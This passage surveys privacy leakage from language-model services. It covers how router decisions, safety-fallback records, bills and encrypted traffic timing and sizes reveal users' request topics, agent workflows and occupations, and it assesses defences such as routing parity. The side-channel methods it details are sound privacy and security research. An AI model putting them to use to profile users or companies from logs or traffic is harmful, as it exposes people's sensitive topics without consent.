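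Domain routers sort requests by subject. vLLM Semantic Router labels a request with a domain, such as health or biology, and uses the label to pick a model. If only health questions go to a certain model, a log entry with that model's name shows that the request was about health.

Routers differ in how much their choices depend on content. Chen cites *Dynamic LLM routers are often misguided* (Wang, White and colleagues, 2026), which tested six commercial routers and found that most sent nearly all questions from any one benchmark to a single model, regardless of difficulty. If they route real traffic the same way, an observer could infer the kind of task from the model's name. At the other extreme, one version of RouteLLM sent every task to the weak model when its threshold didn't suit the pair of models, so its choices revealed nothing about the task. Mixture-of-experts models make a comparable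 choice internally, and the MoEcho attack, presented at the CCS security conference in 2025, showed that their selection of experts leaks attributes of the prompt through hardware.

### Safety fallbacks

AI companies also switch models for safety reasons, and these switches can reveal more about a request's topic than a cost-quality router's choices do. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, classifiers check every request to Claude Fable 5 and 5.1. In Anthropic's apps, flagged requests about biology, chemistry and life sciences go to Opus 5 by default, and those about offensive cybersecurity go to Opus 4.8. The app labels the answer with the model's name, and Anthropic charges for it at that model's rate.

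A recorded switch from Fable to Opus 4.8 in the middle of a conversation therefore suggests a cybersecurity question, though users can also select Opus themselves. The classifiers are deliberately broad. They also check files and search results, so the user may not have written the flagged text.

Developers who use the API can get a more explicit record. *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026) describes a usage field that lists each model that attempted an answer. If no fallback happens, the refusal can include a category such as "cyber" or "bio". An application that logs these fields but discards the text still keeps a topic label. In a session with several agents, only the agent whose request was blocked moves to the fallback model, and it stays there in later turns. The log would show which branch of the workflow involved the flagged material.

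OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes a similar switch, in which monitors moved high-risk traffic from GPT-5.3-Codex to GPT-5.2, a model less capable at cyberattacks. In 2025, ChatGPT's router directed conversations with signs of acute distress to particular models, according to OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025). The head of ChatGPT said in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025) that this happened message by message. A list of the models used could therefore have shown when a conversation became emotional.

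### What the logs keep

Chen's survey of logging practices drew on 59 official documents and source-code files. The six systems that can clearly log requests without their text are OpenRouter, LiteLLM, Kong, Cloudflare, Helicone and AWS. Five routing products also return or record the router's decision in a separate field.

LiteLLM can log why it chose a model. The log line for the "what is" question includes the tier, the score and the features that produced the score, including the matched words "what is". For a keyword rule, the line contains the rule type and the tier. An administrator who knows that only Kubernetes-related words lead to the top tier can infer that the request contained one of them.

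AWS's activity log, CloudTrail, records by default who made each ordinary call to Amazon's Bedrock model service and which model they requested. It keeps these records for 90 days. AWS doesn't log the content of calls unless the customer enables it. The requested model reveals a routing decision only if the customer's own application does the routing. By default, CloudTrail doesn't log model calls made through a newer Bedrock endpoint, because AWS classes them as data events.

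At OpenRouter, every member of an organisation, not just administrators, can see the model, cost and timing of all other members' requests. OpenRouter's *Understand your AI usage* describes charts by agent, app and team member that lead to individual requests. OpenRouter says customers can't have these activity logs deleted.

An administrator could switch on content logging to see what colleagues ask about, but that might break company policy and would capture only future requests. Routing records already cover past ones. Finance staff, outside monitoring companies and anyone who steals or subpoenas the records can't switch on content logging.

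LiteLLM's router classifies the last thing a person wrote and ignores tool output, so an agent's calls for one instruction should tend to stay in the same tier. A change of tier in the routing logs would suggest a new instruction. OpenRouter's Auto Router keeps the same model while an agent's work is going well and may switch when the task gets stuck, so a switch could be a sign of trouble. The Auto Router also assigns each request one of about 30 task types and reports it if the caller asks for metadata. A company that saved those reports would have a direct record of the mix of tasks in its workload. Chen didn't test any of these inferences and measured only whether routing decisions reveal sensitive topics.

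### Measuring the leak on real conversations

Chen ran two cost-quality routers, RouteLLM and notdiamond-0001, on 1.7 million real requests, and used the domain classifier from vLLM Semantic Router as a comparison. About 980,000 of the requests came from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations that includes hashed IP addresses as rough user identifiers. The rest came from LMSYS-Chat-1M, another public collection, which has no user identifiers. For the main results, Chen set each router's threshold so that half of all non-sensitive requests went to the strong model.

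Logs often include token counts, and sensitive requests differ from others in length. To find out what the router's choice reveals beyond length, Chen compared requests of similar length, using ten length groups. As a simplified example with two groups, suppose half of medical requests are short and half are long, and the router sends 40% of other short requests and 64% of other long ones to the strong model. With the same mix of lengths, other requests would reach the strong model 52% of the time. If medical requests reach it only 19% of the time, the length-matched gap is −33 percentage points.

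Chen pre-registered the study, fixing the main tests and their success thresholds in advance. The plans were in a private repository, so their dates come from Chen's own records. Several later analyses were not part of the plans.

The topic labels are a weak point. For harassment, self-harm, sexual content and violence, Chen used the automated moderation flags in the LMSYS data without checking them. Language models labelled the medical requests, and these labels failed the study's validity test, which required 85% of the "medical" labels to be correct. On LMSYS, Chen read the requests and judged 75% of these labels correct. On WildChat, 70% matched reference labels that came from an AI assistant and that no human had checked. Chen therefore treats every medical result as exploratory.

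Repeated prompts caused another problem. In the LMSYS files reserved for confirming the results, 61% of the harassment requests repeated a prompt from the earlier, exploratory files. Chen therefore also calculated the gaps for new prompts only, and for medical requests with each prompt counted once, which gave more reliable figures.

| Topic | RouteLLM, all requests | RouteLLM, new or distinct prompts | notdiamond-0001, all requests |
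|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | −32 | −19 | −28 |
| Self-harm | −24 | −19 | −10 |
| Medical (WildChat) | −33 | −31 | −15 |
| Sexual content | +10 | not listed | −5 |
| Violence | +7 | not listed | −5 |

The figures are length-matched gaps in percentage points, and a negative number means the topic reached the strong model less often. RouteLLM and notdiamond-0001 moved sexual and violent requests in opposite directions, so an observer has to know how the router behaves before interpreting its choices. The size of the gap also depends on the budget. RouteLLM's medical gap was largest, at −35 points, when 55% to 60% of other requests went to the strong model, and shrank to −14 points when only 20% did.

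These gaps would be easier to justify if the strong model helped little on sensitive topics. Chen checked this with RouterBench, a collection of benchmark questions with known results for each model. The routers sent medical, psychology, human-sexuality and law questions to the strong model 13 to 42 points less often than other questions. With the same budget, an ideal router that knew in advance where the strong model would do better had gaps of only 1 to 11 points, so most of the difference was unnecessary for accuracy. RouteLLM did 1.3 points worse than random choice with the same budget, so its choices leaked information without improving the answers.

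### What one decision reveals

In WildChat, RouteLLM sent 19.2% of medical requests and 50% of non-sensitive ones to the strong model, a difference of 0.308. The AUC for a single routing decision is one half plus half this difference, or 0.5 + 0.154 = 0.654. Chen measured it directly as 0.651.

That is too weak to identify individual medical questions. About 3.3% of the WildChat requests had a medical label. Among requests that went to the weak model, the share would be roughly

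(0.033 × 0.808)/(0.033 × 0.808 + 0.967 × 0.5) ≈ 5.2%.

An observer who flagged every request to the weak model would be wrong about 95% of the time.

The amount the router's decision adds to token counts also varies by topic. For harassment, token counts alone gave an AUC of 0.78, and adding the decision raised it by only about 0.01. The decision added 0.11 for medical requests and 0.05 to 0.06 for self-harm.

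### What twenty decisions reveal

Small signals can add up over a user's requests. Chen compared WildChat users whose requests were at least 20% medical with users who had no medical requests. The attacker trained on labelled examples from half of the users, then saw how many of each remaining user's first 20 requests had gone to the strong model.

Suppose frequent medical askers reach the strong model 35% of the time and others 50%. If every request were independent, a count of 5 out of 20 would be

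(0.35/0.50)⁵ × (0.65/0.50)¹⁵ ≈ 8.6

times as likely for a medical asker. In practice the evidence is weaker, because users also differ in ways unrelated to medicine. Someone who only asks for short translations might have a low count every week. A simulation in which users differed only in topic gave an AUC of 0.83, but the measured value for RouteLLM was 0.71.

The test missed its pre-registered target of 0.75, so it failed even if the medical labels are accurate. The task was also easier than a real one, because Chen left out users who asked only a few medical questions. But hashed IP addresses can merge several people into one user or split one person into several, which probably weakened the signal.

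Token counts alone gave an AUC of only 0.54, so most of the signal came from routing. The AUC was 0.66 for notdiamond-0001 and 0.92 for the domain router's health label, but Chen calls the 0.92 an upper estimate because the same label had helped select which messages the language models checked for medical content. A health label can also be misleading. In the LMSYS data, the domain router applied it to 27% of the opening messages flagged for sexual content.

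A finance department could do almost as well as an administrator if its bill showed the number of requests per person and model. On a second split of the users, these counts alone gave an AUC of 0.72, compared with 0.74 for the full log. Using only each person's total cost gave an AUC of 0.65 in a simplified price model. A company-wide bill wouldn't support this attack because it doesn't separate individuals.

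### Equal rates for each topic

The most direct defence is parity, which makes the router send the same share of each topic to the strong model. Suppose 100 of 1,000 requests of similar length are medical, and without parity the router would send 400 requests to the strong model, only 20 of them medical. With parity, it still sends 400, made up of the 40 highest-scoring medical requests and the 360 highest-scoring others.

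With accurate labels, parity reduced RouteLLM's medical gap in WildChat from 33 points to 0.1. On RouterBench, it changed accuracy by at most 0.2 points for either router and lowered costs by 2% to 4%, though gaps of up to 6.4 points remained. RouteLLM's small loss is weak evidence that parity preserves accuracy, since its choices were already worse than random. But notdiamond-0001, which did better than random, and the ideal router also lost almost no accuracy.

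A real service doesn't have perfect labels. Chen found that with a lightweight classifier, parity only halved the medical gap, to 15 points. The operator would also have to keep the classifier's labels out of the logs, since they would reveal the topic more directly than the choice of model does.

Parity protected users less effectively over many requests. It lowered the AUC from 0.72 to 0.65 with the lightweight classifier and to 0.60 with perfect labels. One possible reason is that frequent medical askers' other requests also differ from most people's. Another is that the labels missed some medical requests, which the router continued to send to the weak model.

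Pooling all sensitive topics into one group and equalising only the group's overall rate failed because the topics started with different gaps. On RouterBench, RouteLLM's gap for medical questions went from −24 to +14 points, while the gap for psychology improved only from −42 to −14. On LMSYS, sexual requests, which RouteLLM favoured, offset harassment requests in the combined rate. The harassment gap was still −9 points afterwards, and the self-harm gap barely changed, from −24 to −22.

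### Sticky models and fixed budgets

Some routers can keep using the model they chose for a conversation's first message until the conversation ends. LiteLLM offers this option, once on by default but now off, to preserve prompt caches and avoid errors from switching models mid-conversation. It did little to protect privacy in Chen's tests, lowering the AUC from 0.72 to 0.69. The first message still determines the model, and a user who starts many conversations still leaves many routing decisions in the log. Assigning each user one permanent model lowered the AUC to 0.60, but it stops the router from adapting to what returning users ask.

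Chen also tried limiting how far each user's count of strong-model answers could differ from half of their requests. With a margin of one, a user with 20 requests had to have 9, 10 or 11 strong-model answers. The count still helped distinguish frequent medical askers, 60.5% of whom ended at 9, from users with no medical requests, 34.4% of whom did. The AUC for separating the two groups by count was 0.67.

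An exact rate removes the margin. The router chooses freely for a user's first request and must choose the other model for the second, then chooses freely for the third, and so on. Suppose it would have picked strong, weak, weak, weak, strong, strong. The user gets

strong, weak, weak, strong, strong, weak.

After an even number of requests, half have gone to the strong model, so the count gives no information and its AUC is 0.50. After an odd number, the count shows the latest free choice, and with five requests the AUC was 0.63.

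The exact rate doesn't protect against someone who can read the log in order. The odd-numbered decisions are still the router's own, and the even-numbered ones are their opposites. An attacker who ignored this pattern had an AUC of 0.53 after 20 requests, but one who used only the ten odd-numbered decisions reached 0.73. Without any defence, the full log gave 0.74 for the same users. Chen added the odd-numbered attack after seeing the other results, and it relies on the same doubtful medical labels, but the pattern follows from the rule. The exact rate also kept only 23% of routing's benefit over random choice, by the router's own estimates.

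Deleting records sooner limits how much history can be stolen or subpoenaed, but an attack on undefended RouteLLM needed only five requests to reach an AUC of 0.68. LiteLLM keeps its spending records indefinitely unless the operator sets a retention period.

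## Identifying models and kinds of request from encrypted traffic

An eavesdropper on the network can use encrypted traffic to identify the model and, less reliably, the kind of request, even without the logs and bills that name the model.

### What encryption leaves visible

HTTPS encrypts traffic with TLS, which leaves the timing, direction and size of messages visible. *Whisper Leak* (McDonald and Bar Or, 2025) explains that an encrypted message is as long as the original plus a small constant.

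Suppose a server streams one token per message, and formatting and encryption add 100 bytes. A 103-byte message then contains a three-character token. In 2024, Weiss and colleagues used token lengths inferred this way to reconstruct about a quarter of the text of chatbot answers. Some services send several tokens together, which hides the individual lengths but not always the number of tokens. When Carlini and Nasr tested Claude 3 (*Remote Timing Attacks on Efficient Language Model Inference*, 2024), each token came in its own wrapper of about 150 bytes, so an observer could tell from a packet's size how many tokens it held.

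*MINT* (Nguyen, Kempiak and colleagues, 2026) divides a request to a model's API into four stages: setting up the connection, uploading the prompt, a nearly silent wait, and the response. An observer can estimate the time to first token from the length of the wait. The timing of the response was similar over Ethernet, Wi-Fi and 5G, so an observer may not need training data from the victim's type of connection. Requests from a web browser are harder to divide into stages because a single prompt produced several parallel connections.

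Researchers often group packets into bursts, but they define a burst in two ways. Pouryousef and colleagues define it as a run of data packets in one direction, which ends when data flows the other way. *Characterizing AI Service Traffic for 6G* (Bouazizi, 2026) instead starts a new burst when the gap between packets exceeds a threshold of 10 or 100 milliseconds. Suppose a server sends packets at 0, 20, 40, 300 and 320 milliseconds and the client sends nothing in between. These packets form one burst under the first definition. Under the second, they form two bursts with the 100-millisecond threshold and five with the 10-millisecond one.

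### Which model is answering

Pouryousef and colleagues ran ten open models on their own server and sent each model 60 prompts 100 times, for 60,000 interactions in total. A classifier identified the model from its traffic with 97.7% balanced accuracy, compared with 10% for guessing.

To find out which features mattered, the researchers repeated the test with one recording per model and prompt. The classifier was right 95.7% of the time when it used all the features.

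| Features | Accuracy with only these | Accuracy without these |
|---|---|---|
| Bursts | 94.2% | 86.3% |
| Packet sizes | 87.8% | 95.8% |
| Timing | 66.5% | 95.7% |
| Order of packets | 48.0% | 95.8% |
| Transmission rate | 47.8% | 97.3% |
| Total volume and direction | 30.2% | 96.3% |

The first column is biased towards bursts, which had 75 features while the other groups had 10 to 28. The second column is better evidence, because accuracy fell only when the burst features were removed. Total volume is a weak indicator of the model because it depends heavily on the prompt. Burst features reflect how the server divides its answer into messages, which differs between models. They also capture much of the information in packet sizes and timing.

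A second analysis measured, in bits, how much information traffic features give about which model is in use. Identifying one of ten equally likely models takes log₂ 10 = 3.32 bits. The number of bytes per burst provided 3.02 bits, and the gaps between packets provided 1.68.

Some of this information may have little to do with how a model writes. The smallest burst in a response was nearly always the same size for a given model, and the ten models produced eight different sizes. Pouryousef and colleagues suggest that this burst may contain technical records from the serving software. If these records included the model's name, for example, the length of the name alone would distinguish many models. A software update could then change the fingerprint even if the model stayed the same.

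The fingerprint can also distinguish closely related models. Two of the ten were versions of the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, one with further training in scientific reasoning. The classifier recognised them 100% and 96.7% of the time.

Accuracy fell from 98.5% with five candidate models to 92.2% with twenty. Random guessing would be right 20% and 5% of the time, respectively. A simpler classifier with 35 features fell from 76.0% to 48.8%. An observer who sees the server's address usually knows the provider and only has to choose among that provider's models. However, those models may share serving software, which could make their traffic more alike than in this experiment.

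Accuracy fell more when conditions differed between training and use than when there were more candidates. When the researchers added instructions around the prompts, the accuracy of a classifier trained on the original prompts fell from 93.2% to 69.5%. Changing the temperature, which controls how random the model's choice of words is, reduced accuracy to between 75.0% and 88.8%. On a shared service, other users' requests also change the time between tokens, which could cause a similar mismatch.

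Fingerprints can also go out of date. Carlini and Nasr trained an attack to tell two prompts apart by timing, then repeated it for a month. It kept working on Claude, became gradually less accurate on GPT-4, and suddenly became no better than guessing on GPT-3.5, probably because OpenAI had changed how it served the model.

### What kind of request it is

Pouryousef and colleagues' benchmark has 60 prompts in six categories: summarisation, code, mathematics, logic, technical explanation and adversarial requests. They trained a separate classifier for each model and tested it on prompts left out of its training data.

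Request size is an easy clue. The median summarisation request was 1,388 bytes, presumably because it included the text to summarise, while the medians for the other categories were between 78 and 283 bytes. Requests alone gave an accuracy of 51.7%. But users can easily make a prompt longer or shorter, so the main test used only responses, which gave an accuracy of 67.4%, compared with 16.7% for guessing. This test did not use burst features, and packet sizes and timing contributed about equally.

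The classifier recognised 80% of summarisation requests but only 53% of code requests, and it mistook 16% of code requests for mathematics. Each category had just ten prompts. Sending each prompt 100 times measures that prompt precisely but doesn't show how well the classifier would handle the much greater variety of requests on a real service.

An attacker who knows the application can distinguish more specific topics. *NetEcho* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) identified topics in medical and legal conversations with about 90% accuracy, even though the tested applications grouped or padded their tokens. The attacker in this study knows which model the application uses and can send it similar requests to collect training data for the attack.

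### Finding one topic among thousands

McDonald and Bar Or tested whether an observer could pick out conversations about one sensitive topic, the legality of money laundering. They sent 100 versions of a question about it to 28 commercial models, 100 times each, along with 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora. Their classifiers had to recognise versions of the question they hadn't seen in training.

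For 17 of the 28 models, the best classifier had an average precision above 97%. The lowest was 71%, for one of Amazon's Nova models, and guessing would give about 50%. Packet sizes alone were usually enough. For Mistral Large, packet sizes alone gave 100%, while timing alone gave 64%. McDonald and Bar Or collected the data before OpenAI, Microsoft, Mistral and xAI introduced defences in 2025, so the scores don't describe those services today.

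Sensitive conversations are much rarer in real traffic, so the researchers also projected the results to 10,000 unrelated conversations for each one about money laundering. They projected that an observer could find 20% of the target conversations with 100% precision (no false alarms) for the same 17 models, and 50% with the same precision for eight of them.

These projections are fragile. On OpenAI's o1-mini, the projected precision falls from 100% to 10.5% when the observer tries to find half of the target conversations. A single false alarm among about 2,340 unrelated questions would produce that result, so a projection of 100% seems to mean no false alarms among roughly that many questions. With 95% confidence, this shows only that the true false-alarm rate is below about 0.13%. At a rate of 0.13%, an observer who finds 20% of the targets in traffic with five target conversations and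 50,000 others would get one correct detection and about 64 false alarms, a precision of only 1.5%. The true precision may be far higher, but the test was too small to show it. McDonald and Bar Or themselves call for a conservative reading.

The choice of unrelated questions may also have made the task easier. Quora questions cover many subjects, so probably only a few were about topics close to money laundering, such as tax evasion.

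### Speculative decoding

Speculative decoding, a technique that speeds up generation, adds another signal. A small model or other fast method guesses the next few tokens, and the large model checks the guesses in one pass, keeping those before the first mistake. A step might produce four tokens when the guesses are right and one when they are wrong, so predictable text arrives faster and in larger groups.

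Carlini and Nasr showed in 2024 that GPT-4 Turbo answered easy requests, such as counting to 100, twice as fast as harder ones, such as writing a program. They didn't know which technique OpenAI used to speed up generation. From packet timing and sizes on the ChatGPT website, they could tell medical questions from programming questions about 80% of the time after one message.

In *When Speculation Spills Secrets*, Wei, Abdulrazzag and colleagues (2024) tested four methods of speculative decoding, using packet sizes to estimate how many tokens each step produced. They recorded up to 30 answers to each of 50 medical questions, then tried to identify which question a new answer belonged to. Random guessing would be right 2% of the time.

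| Method | Same questions, temperature 0.3 | Same questions, temperature 1.0 | Reworded questions, best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| REST | 100% | 99.6% | 40% |
| BiLD | 95.2% | 63.6% | 20% |
| LADE | 91.6% | 61.2% | 18.8% |
| EAGLE | 77.6% | 24.0% | Not tested |

REST guesses by looking up similar text in a stored collection, and its pattern of right and wrong guesses hardly changed between runs. The EAGLE test used a vLLM server more than 1,500 miles from the client. In that test, 77.6% of the questions could be identified from packet sizes, but only 14.4% from timing. Simulating heavy server load lowered the timing figure to 6.4%.

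The last column is more relevant to a service's mix of requests, because an observer rarely knows the exact wording of the questions. In another test, the attacker trained on questions about 50 common diseases without knowing what users would ask. The attacker guessed a disease with symptoms similar to those of the right one in 23% to 36% of cases, compared with 6% for random choice.

### From single requests to a service's mix

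An observer would estimate workload composition by classifying many requests and counting the results. Individual mistakes matter less here, because an observer who knows the error rates can correct the totals.

In Pouryousef and colleagues' test, the classifier recognised 52.8% of code requests, and its precision implies that it labelled about 7.5% of other requests as code. Suppose 30% of a service's requests are about code. The classifier would then report

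0.528 × 30% + 0.075 × 70% ≈ 21%.

An observer who knows both rates can work backwards from the 21% to

(0.21 − 0.075)/(0.528 − 0.075) ≈ 30%.

A classifier that misses nearly half of code requests could therefore still give a good estimate of their share, but only if its error rates are known accurately. If it recognised only 40% of the service's real code requests, it would label about 17% of requests as code, and the same correction would give 21% instead of 30%.

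Laboratory error rates may well be wrong for a real service. All the models in the benchmark had about 3 to 15 billion parameters and ran on the researchers' own server. The set of six labels was also closed, so a translation request or a role-play conversation would still get one of them. *SkillWatermark* (2026) makes the related criticism that traffic classifiers' success depends on whether the user's prompt is in the training data.

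A closed set isn't always a serious problem. In *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis*, Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025) added unknown agents to a test with 50 known ones, and the median F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell only from above 0.85 to above 0.80. Nobody seems to have repeated this test for categories of ordinary requests.

The benchmark also assumes that the observer knows when each interaction begins and ends. Pouryousef and colleagues took these times from their own logs, and Bouazizi's testbed uses recorded session boundaries to split connections that stay open. If a real observer misjudged the boundaries, both the features and the number of requests would be wrong.

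### Many users behind one gateway

A company's gateway may send all its employees' requests to a provider from a single address. If it opens a new connection for each request, the observer can still separate the requests and classify each one. The observer no longer knows which employee sent each request, but can estimate the mix of models and kinds of request without that information.

Identification becomes much harder if the gateway sends many requests over one connection, or if a VPN combines all the connections. Suppose 20 answers are streaming at once, each with a packet every 20 milliseconds. The observer sees a packet every millisecond on average, which hides the speed of any one answer. Each new request also interrupts the flow of incoming data, which ends a burst under Pouryousef and colleagues' definition. The burst features would then depend on the timing of other people's requests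 as well as on the model.

No published study appears to have measured how well an observer can identify models or request types in such a mixture. The closest evidence comes from attacks that identify which websites someone visits. *DEMUX* (2026) separates web pages that load at the same time in several browser tabs. In tests where one page in each recording was not on the attacker's list, its precision was 91% with two tabs and 95% with five. An attacker can therefore handle some overlap, but a busy gateway could carry dozens of answers at once, many from the same model and hard to tell apart.

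An observer could instead look only at the total bytes sent and received. In Bouazizi's measurements, image generation returned about 13,000 bytes for every byte sent, while questions about videos sent about 300 bytes for every byte returned. A gateway that mostly uploads data is therefore probably not serving mainly image generation. But a few large responses can dominate the totals. If an image takes 1.3 megabytes and a chat answer takes 2 kilobytes, one image adds as much traffic as 650 chat answers, so a service could handle hundreds of times more chats than images and still look like an image generator.

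## Recognising agent workflows

An agent reveals more to an eavesdropper than a chatbot does, because one task produces a long sequence of calls. Even if the eavesdropper can't tell what any single call is about, the number of calls, their sizes and the pauses between them may show what the agent is doing.

### What an agent adds to the traffic

Yuan and colleagues ran Claude Code with two open models on five collections of tasks. Most pairings of model and collection averaged 12 to 62 turns per task, where a turn is one model response and the tool calls it triggers. The agent adds its own output and the tools' results to the conversation, so the model's input grows with each turn. On SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of software tasks, the conversation reached 69,000 to 80,000 tokens on average. If the agent's program resends the whole conversation with every call to the model, an observer sees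 the uploads grow to about 300 kilobytes, assuming four characters per token.

Tools add pauses and different kinds of data to an agent's traffic. In examples recorded by Zhang and colleagues, who built the AgentPrint attack on agent traffic, text-only chat produced a fairly even flow. Image generation began with a short text description, followed by a wait and then a large burst. An agent that drew diagrams sent a written layout, made one call to an outside service, sent nothing for a long time and finished with several small requests from the user's browser.

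Work done by a team of agents also branches. *Nalar* (2026) describes a software project in which a manager agent splits a request into subtasks, engineer agents carry them out using documentation and web searches, and a testing agent runs the result. If a test fails, the work goes back for another attempt. From outside, this could look like several streams of calls that start together, then a pause, and sometimes the same pattern again.

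The pattern depends on the model as well as the task. On data analytics tasks, Yuan and colleagues found that the Gemma model averaged 18 turns with step-by-step reasoning switched on and 109 with it off. The main cause was failed edits. Without reasoning, the agent attempted 2,757 file edits, and 95.4% of them failed. A long run of similar calls may therefore come from a stuck agent rather than a task with many parts.

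### A plan, search, write and review task

Suppose a user asks a team of agents for a briefing on battery recycling. The agents run on the user's laptop and call a model in the cloud, and an eavesdropper records the laptop's encrypted traffic. The times below are invented, but the pattern follows from how such a team works.

| Time | Visible traffic | Likely step |
|---|---|---|
| 0–6 s | One small upload to the model service and a short answer | A planner divides up the task |
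| 6–7 s | Three uploads almost at once | Three search agents start in parallel |
| 7–40 s | Short model answers alternating with downloads from many websites | The agents search and read |
| 40–52 s | Two streams stop and one continues | The planner waits for the slowest agent |
| 52–53 s | One upload much larger than any before | The planner collects the results |
| 53–90 s | A long, steady answer | The model writes the draft |
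| 90–96 s | Another large upload and a short answer | A reviewer comments on the draft |
| 96–125 s | A second long answer | The model revises the draft |

Each of these readings could be wrong. The three simultaneous uploads could come from three separate programs, and the last long answer could be a reply to a follow-up question. Silence is the hardest to interpret, because a two-minute gap looks the same whether the agent is running tests on the laptop or waiting for the user to approve an action.

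Real recordings show a similar but less tidy pattern. *ANT* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) recorded 3,114 agent runs and matched the traffic to the agents' own logs. In one run, the agent started the task, searched the web, fetched a page, searched again and wrote its answer. Bursts of traffic tended to appear near the start of each step. However, Claude Code passes web searches to the model provider, so a search produced mostly traffic with that provider. Fetching a page produced an address lookup and a download from the website. An observer would therefore need to know which agent program was running to recognise a search.

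### Ten tasks for teams of agents

As part of their benchmark, Pouryousef and colleagues tested whether traffic reveals what a team of agents is working on. Teams of two to five agents worked on ten types of task: bargaining, research, coding, database problems, bug fixing, software issues, report writing, clinical reasoning, contract analysis and debate. Each type had 15 tasks, which the researchers ran up to 15 times each with two forms of coordination. In the star form, a central planner handled all communication. In the graph form, every agent could talk to every other agent.

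The observer saw only the encrypted traffic between the agents and their model. The classifier had to identify the type of each task, using tasks it hadn't seen in training. The figures below are balanced accuracies, and random guessing would give 10%.

| What the classifier used | Graph | Star |
|---|---|---|
| All 247 traffic features | 85.3% | 86.0% |
| Workflow features only | 54.0% | 58.7% |
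| Traffic of one agent | 66.5% | 78.0% |
| Traffic of up to four agents | 84.3% | 85.9% |

The workflow features cover timing, pauses, direction and progress over time, but not the sizes of packets and bursts. They are better evidence than the full set of features that different tasks have recognisably different patterns of work. In the full set, the most useful feature was the size of the agents' outgoing bursts, which depends on how much text they send to the model. Burst size could partly reflect the length of the instructions given to each type of team, and another company's contract-analysis team would have different instructions.

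The results for a single agent matter because a real eavesdropper may see only part of a team, for example if the agents run in different offices. Most of the accuracy remained when only one agent was visible. Each agent had a specialised role, so an eavesdropper may have been able to infer from its calls what the others were doing.

A change in coordination reduced accuracy more. When the researchers trained a classifier on one form and tested it on the other, accuracy fell from 83% to 52%, so part of what the classifier had learned was how the team was organised. The fall suggests that the two forms produce different traffic. But the researchers did not try to infer the form of coordination itself, so the result doesn't show that an observer could tell a planner-led team from a group of equals when the task is unknown.

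All the agents used the same small model, Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters, on the researchers' own server. Yuan and colleagues' results for Gemma suggest that a different model could change the number of calls considerably. The researchers recorded the traffic inside the server, so it included no real network delays. The paper's abstract gives 2,838 executions and an accuracy of up to 90.7%, while its body reports 3,970 usable executions and the lower figures in the table.

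### Identifying the agent and its user

AgentPrint instead examines traffic between a user and an agent hosted in the cloud. Zhang and colleagues divided each recording into short time slices, counted the packets and bytes in each, and trained a neural network on the counts. The network distinguished five kinds of behaviour with 94.1% accuracy and 50 individual agents with 86.7% accuracy, compared with 2% for random guessing among the 50 agents.

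The researchers wrote prompts that would make each agent use its main function, because an agent that writes emails may answer a casual health question like any chatbot, without using its tools. The accuracy therefore applies to prompts that use an agent's main function, and it would probably be lower across all the prompts people send.

Zhang and colleagues then used the identified agents to guess users' occupations. They scored how well each agent's functions fit the work of different occupations, combined the scores for all the agents a user had used, and ranked 12 groups of occupations. Three groups picked at random would include the right one 25% of the time.

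| Users | Right group among the top three |
|---|---|
| 3,306 simulated users in 551 occupations well suited to language models | 73.9% |
| 5,538 simulated users in all 923 occupations | 58.9% |
| 49 real users | 69.1% |

The results for real users are based on 49 participants' preferences for different agents, and this small sample gives a margin of error of about 13 percentage points either way. Accuracy improved when the observer saw more of a user's agents, and it rose almost in proportion to how reliably the observer identified them. An observer could profile a company the same way, since regular use of contract-review or drug-discovery agents would hint at its current projects.

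An employer might want to use such methods to find agents that staff have installed without permission, but *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) lists practical obstacles. The employer needs a recording point on the network path and a trained classifier for each agent and provider. The result is only a probability, and it doesn't identify the program or person responsible.

### Research agents and the websites they visit

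When an agent browses from the user's own machine, an observer can usually see which sites it contacts. Running the model locally doesn't prevent this. In *Network-Level Prompt and Trait Leakage in Local Research Agents*, Jeong, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2025) assumed an observer, such as an internet provider, who sees domain names, times and data sizes but not full addresses or page contents. The agents in the study visited roughly 70 to 140 domains per question, and an observer can infer a good deal about the question from that list.

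The attack needed little training. The researchers showed a language model five lists of domains, each with the prompt behind it, then had it guess the prompt behind a new list. A second language model scored the guesses from 0 to 1 on several aspects. For the agent GPT Researcher, the guesses averaged 0.77 for the kind of task and 0.74 for the kind of source, but only 0.52 for the exact subject.

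The scoring is deliberately generous about wording, so these scores don't mean the attack recovered three quarters of the prompts. If the user asked for a comparison of digital nomad visas in Italy and Spain, a guess about work visas in southern Europe would count as a success. A stricter rating of overall similarity averaged 0.42. Each test used only 20 prompts.

The attack still worked when the observer saw only some of the domains. With 40% visible, the score for identifying the kind of task was almost unchanged at 0.77, and with 10% it was 0.61. Even with 2% it was 0.35, so a score above zero can come from very weak evidence. Adding the times of the visits did not consistently improve the results, so the site names were more useful to this observer than the timing.

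The study also tried to profile users over a week. The users were invented people, each described by 32 traits, and a language model wrote three to five prompts for each of their seven sessions. With all seven sessions, the attack typically inferred 12 to 14 traits with a score above 0.7, and at most 19. With three sessions, it usually inferred 6 to 10. The researchers chose five traits per person to work into the prompts, openly or indirectly, which probably made those traits easier to infer than in real use. Some scores may also be high because most people share the same answer. For example, veteran status scored 0.90, but most people aren't veterans.

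The order of the visits also contains information about the workflow, because the agent chooses its next site after reading the last one. *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (2026) found this loop in four agents, including OpenAI's Codex, and reports that both the retrieved pages and the user's private context affected the next request. It calculates that the presence or absence of a request can carry at most one bit, while its timing can carry up to log₂ b bits if an observer can distinguish b delays, or three bits per request for eight delays. Varying network delays would reduce this in practice.

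Jeong and colleagues assume that the user has no VPN and that domain names are visible, but encrypted address lookups and newer versions of TLS can hide those names. The method also doesn't apply to someone watching the user of a cloud-based research agent, because the provider's servers visit the websites.

### Which document a retrieval pipeline fetched

An agent that searches a private document collection may contact no outside websites, but if it shares a prefix cache with other tenants, one of them may be able to find out which document it used. Sun and Xiao tested this with LlamaIndex, a popular toolkit for applications that look up text before answering. They loaded it with 48 Wikipedia articles, split into 429 chunks. When the victim asked a question, the application found relevant chunks and put them in the prompt.

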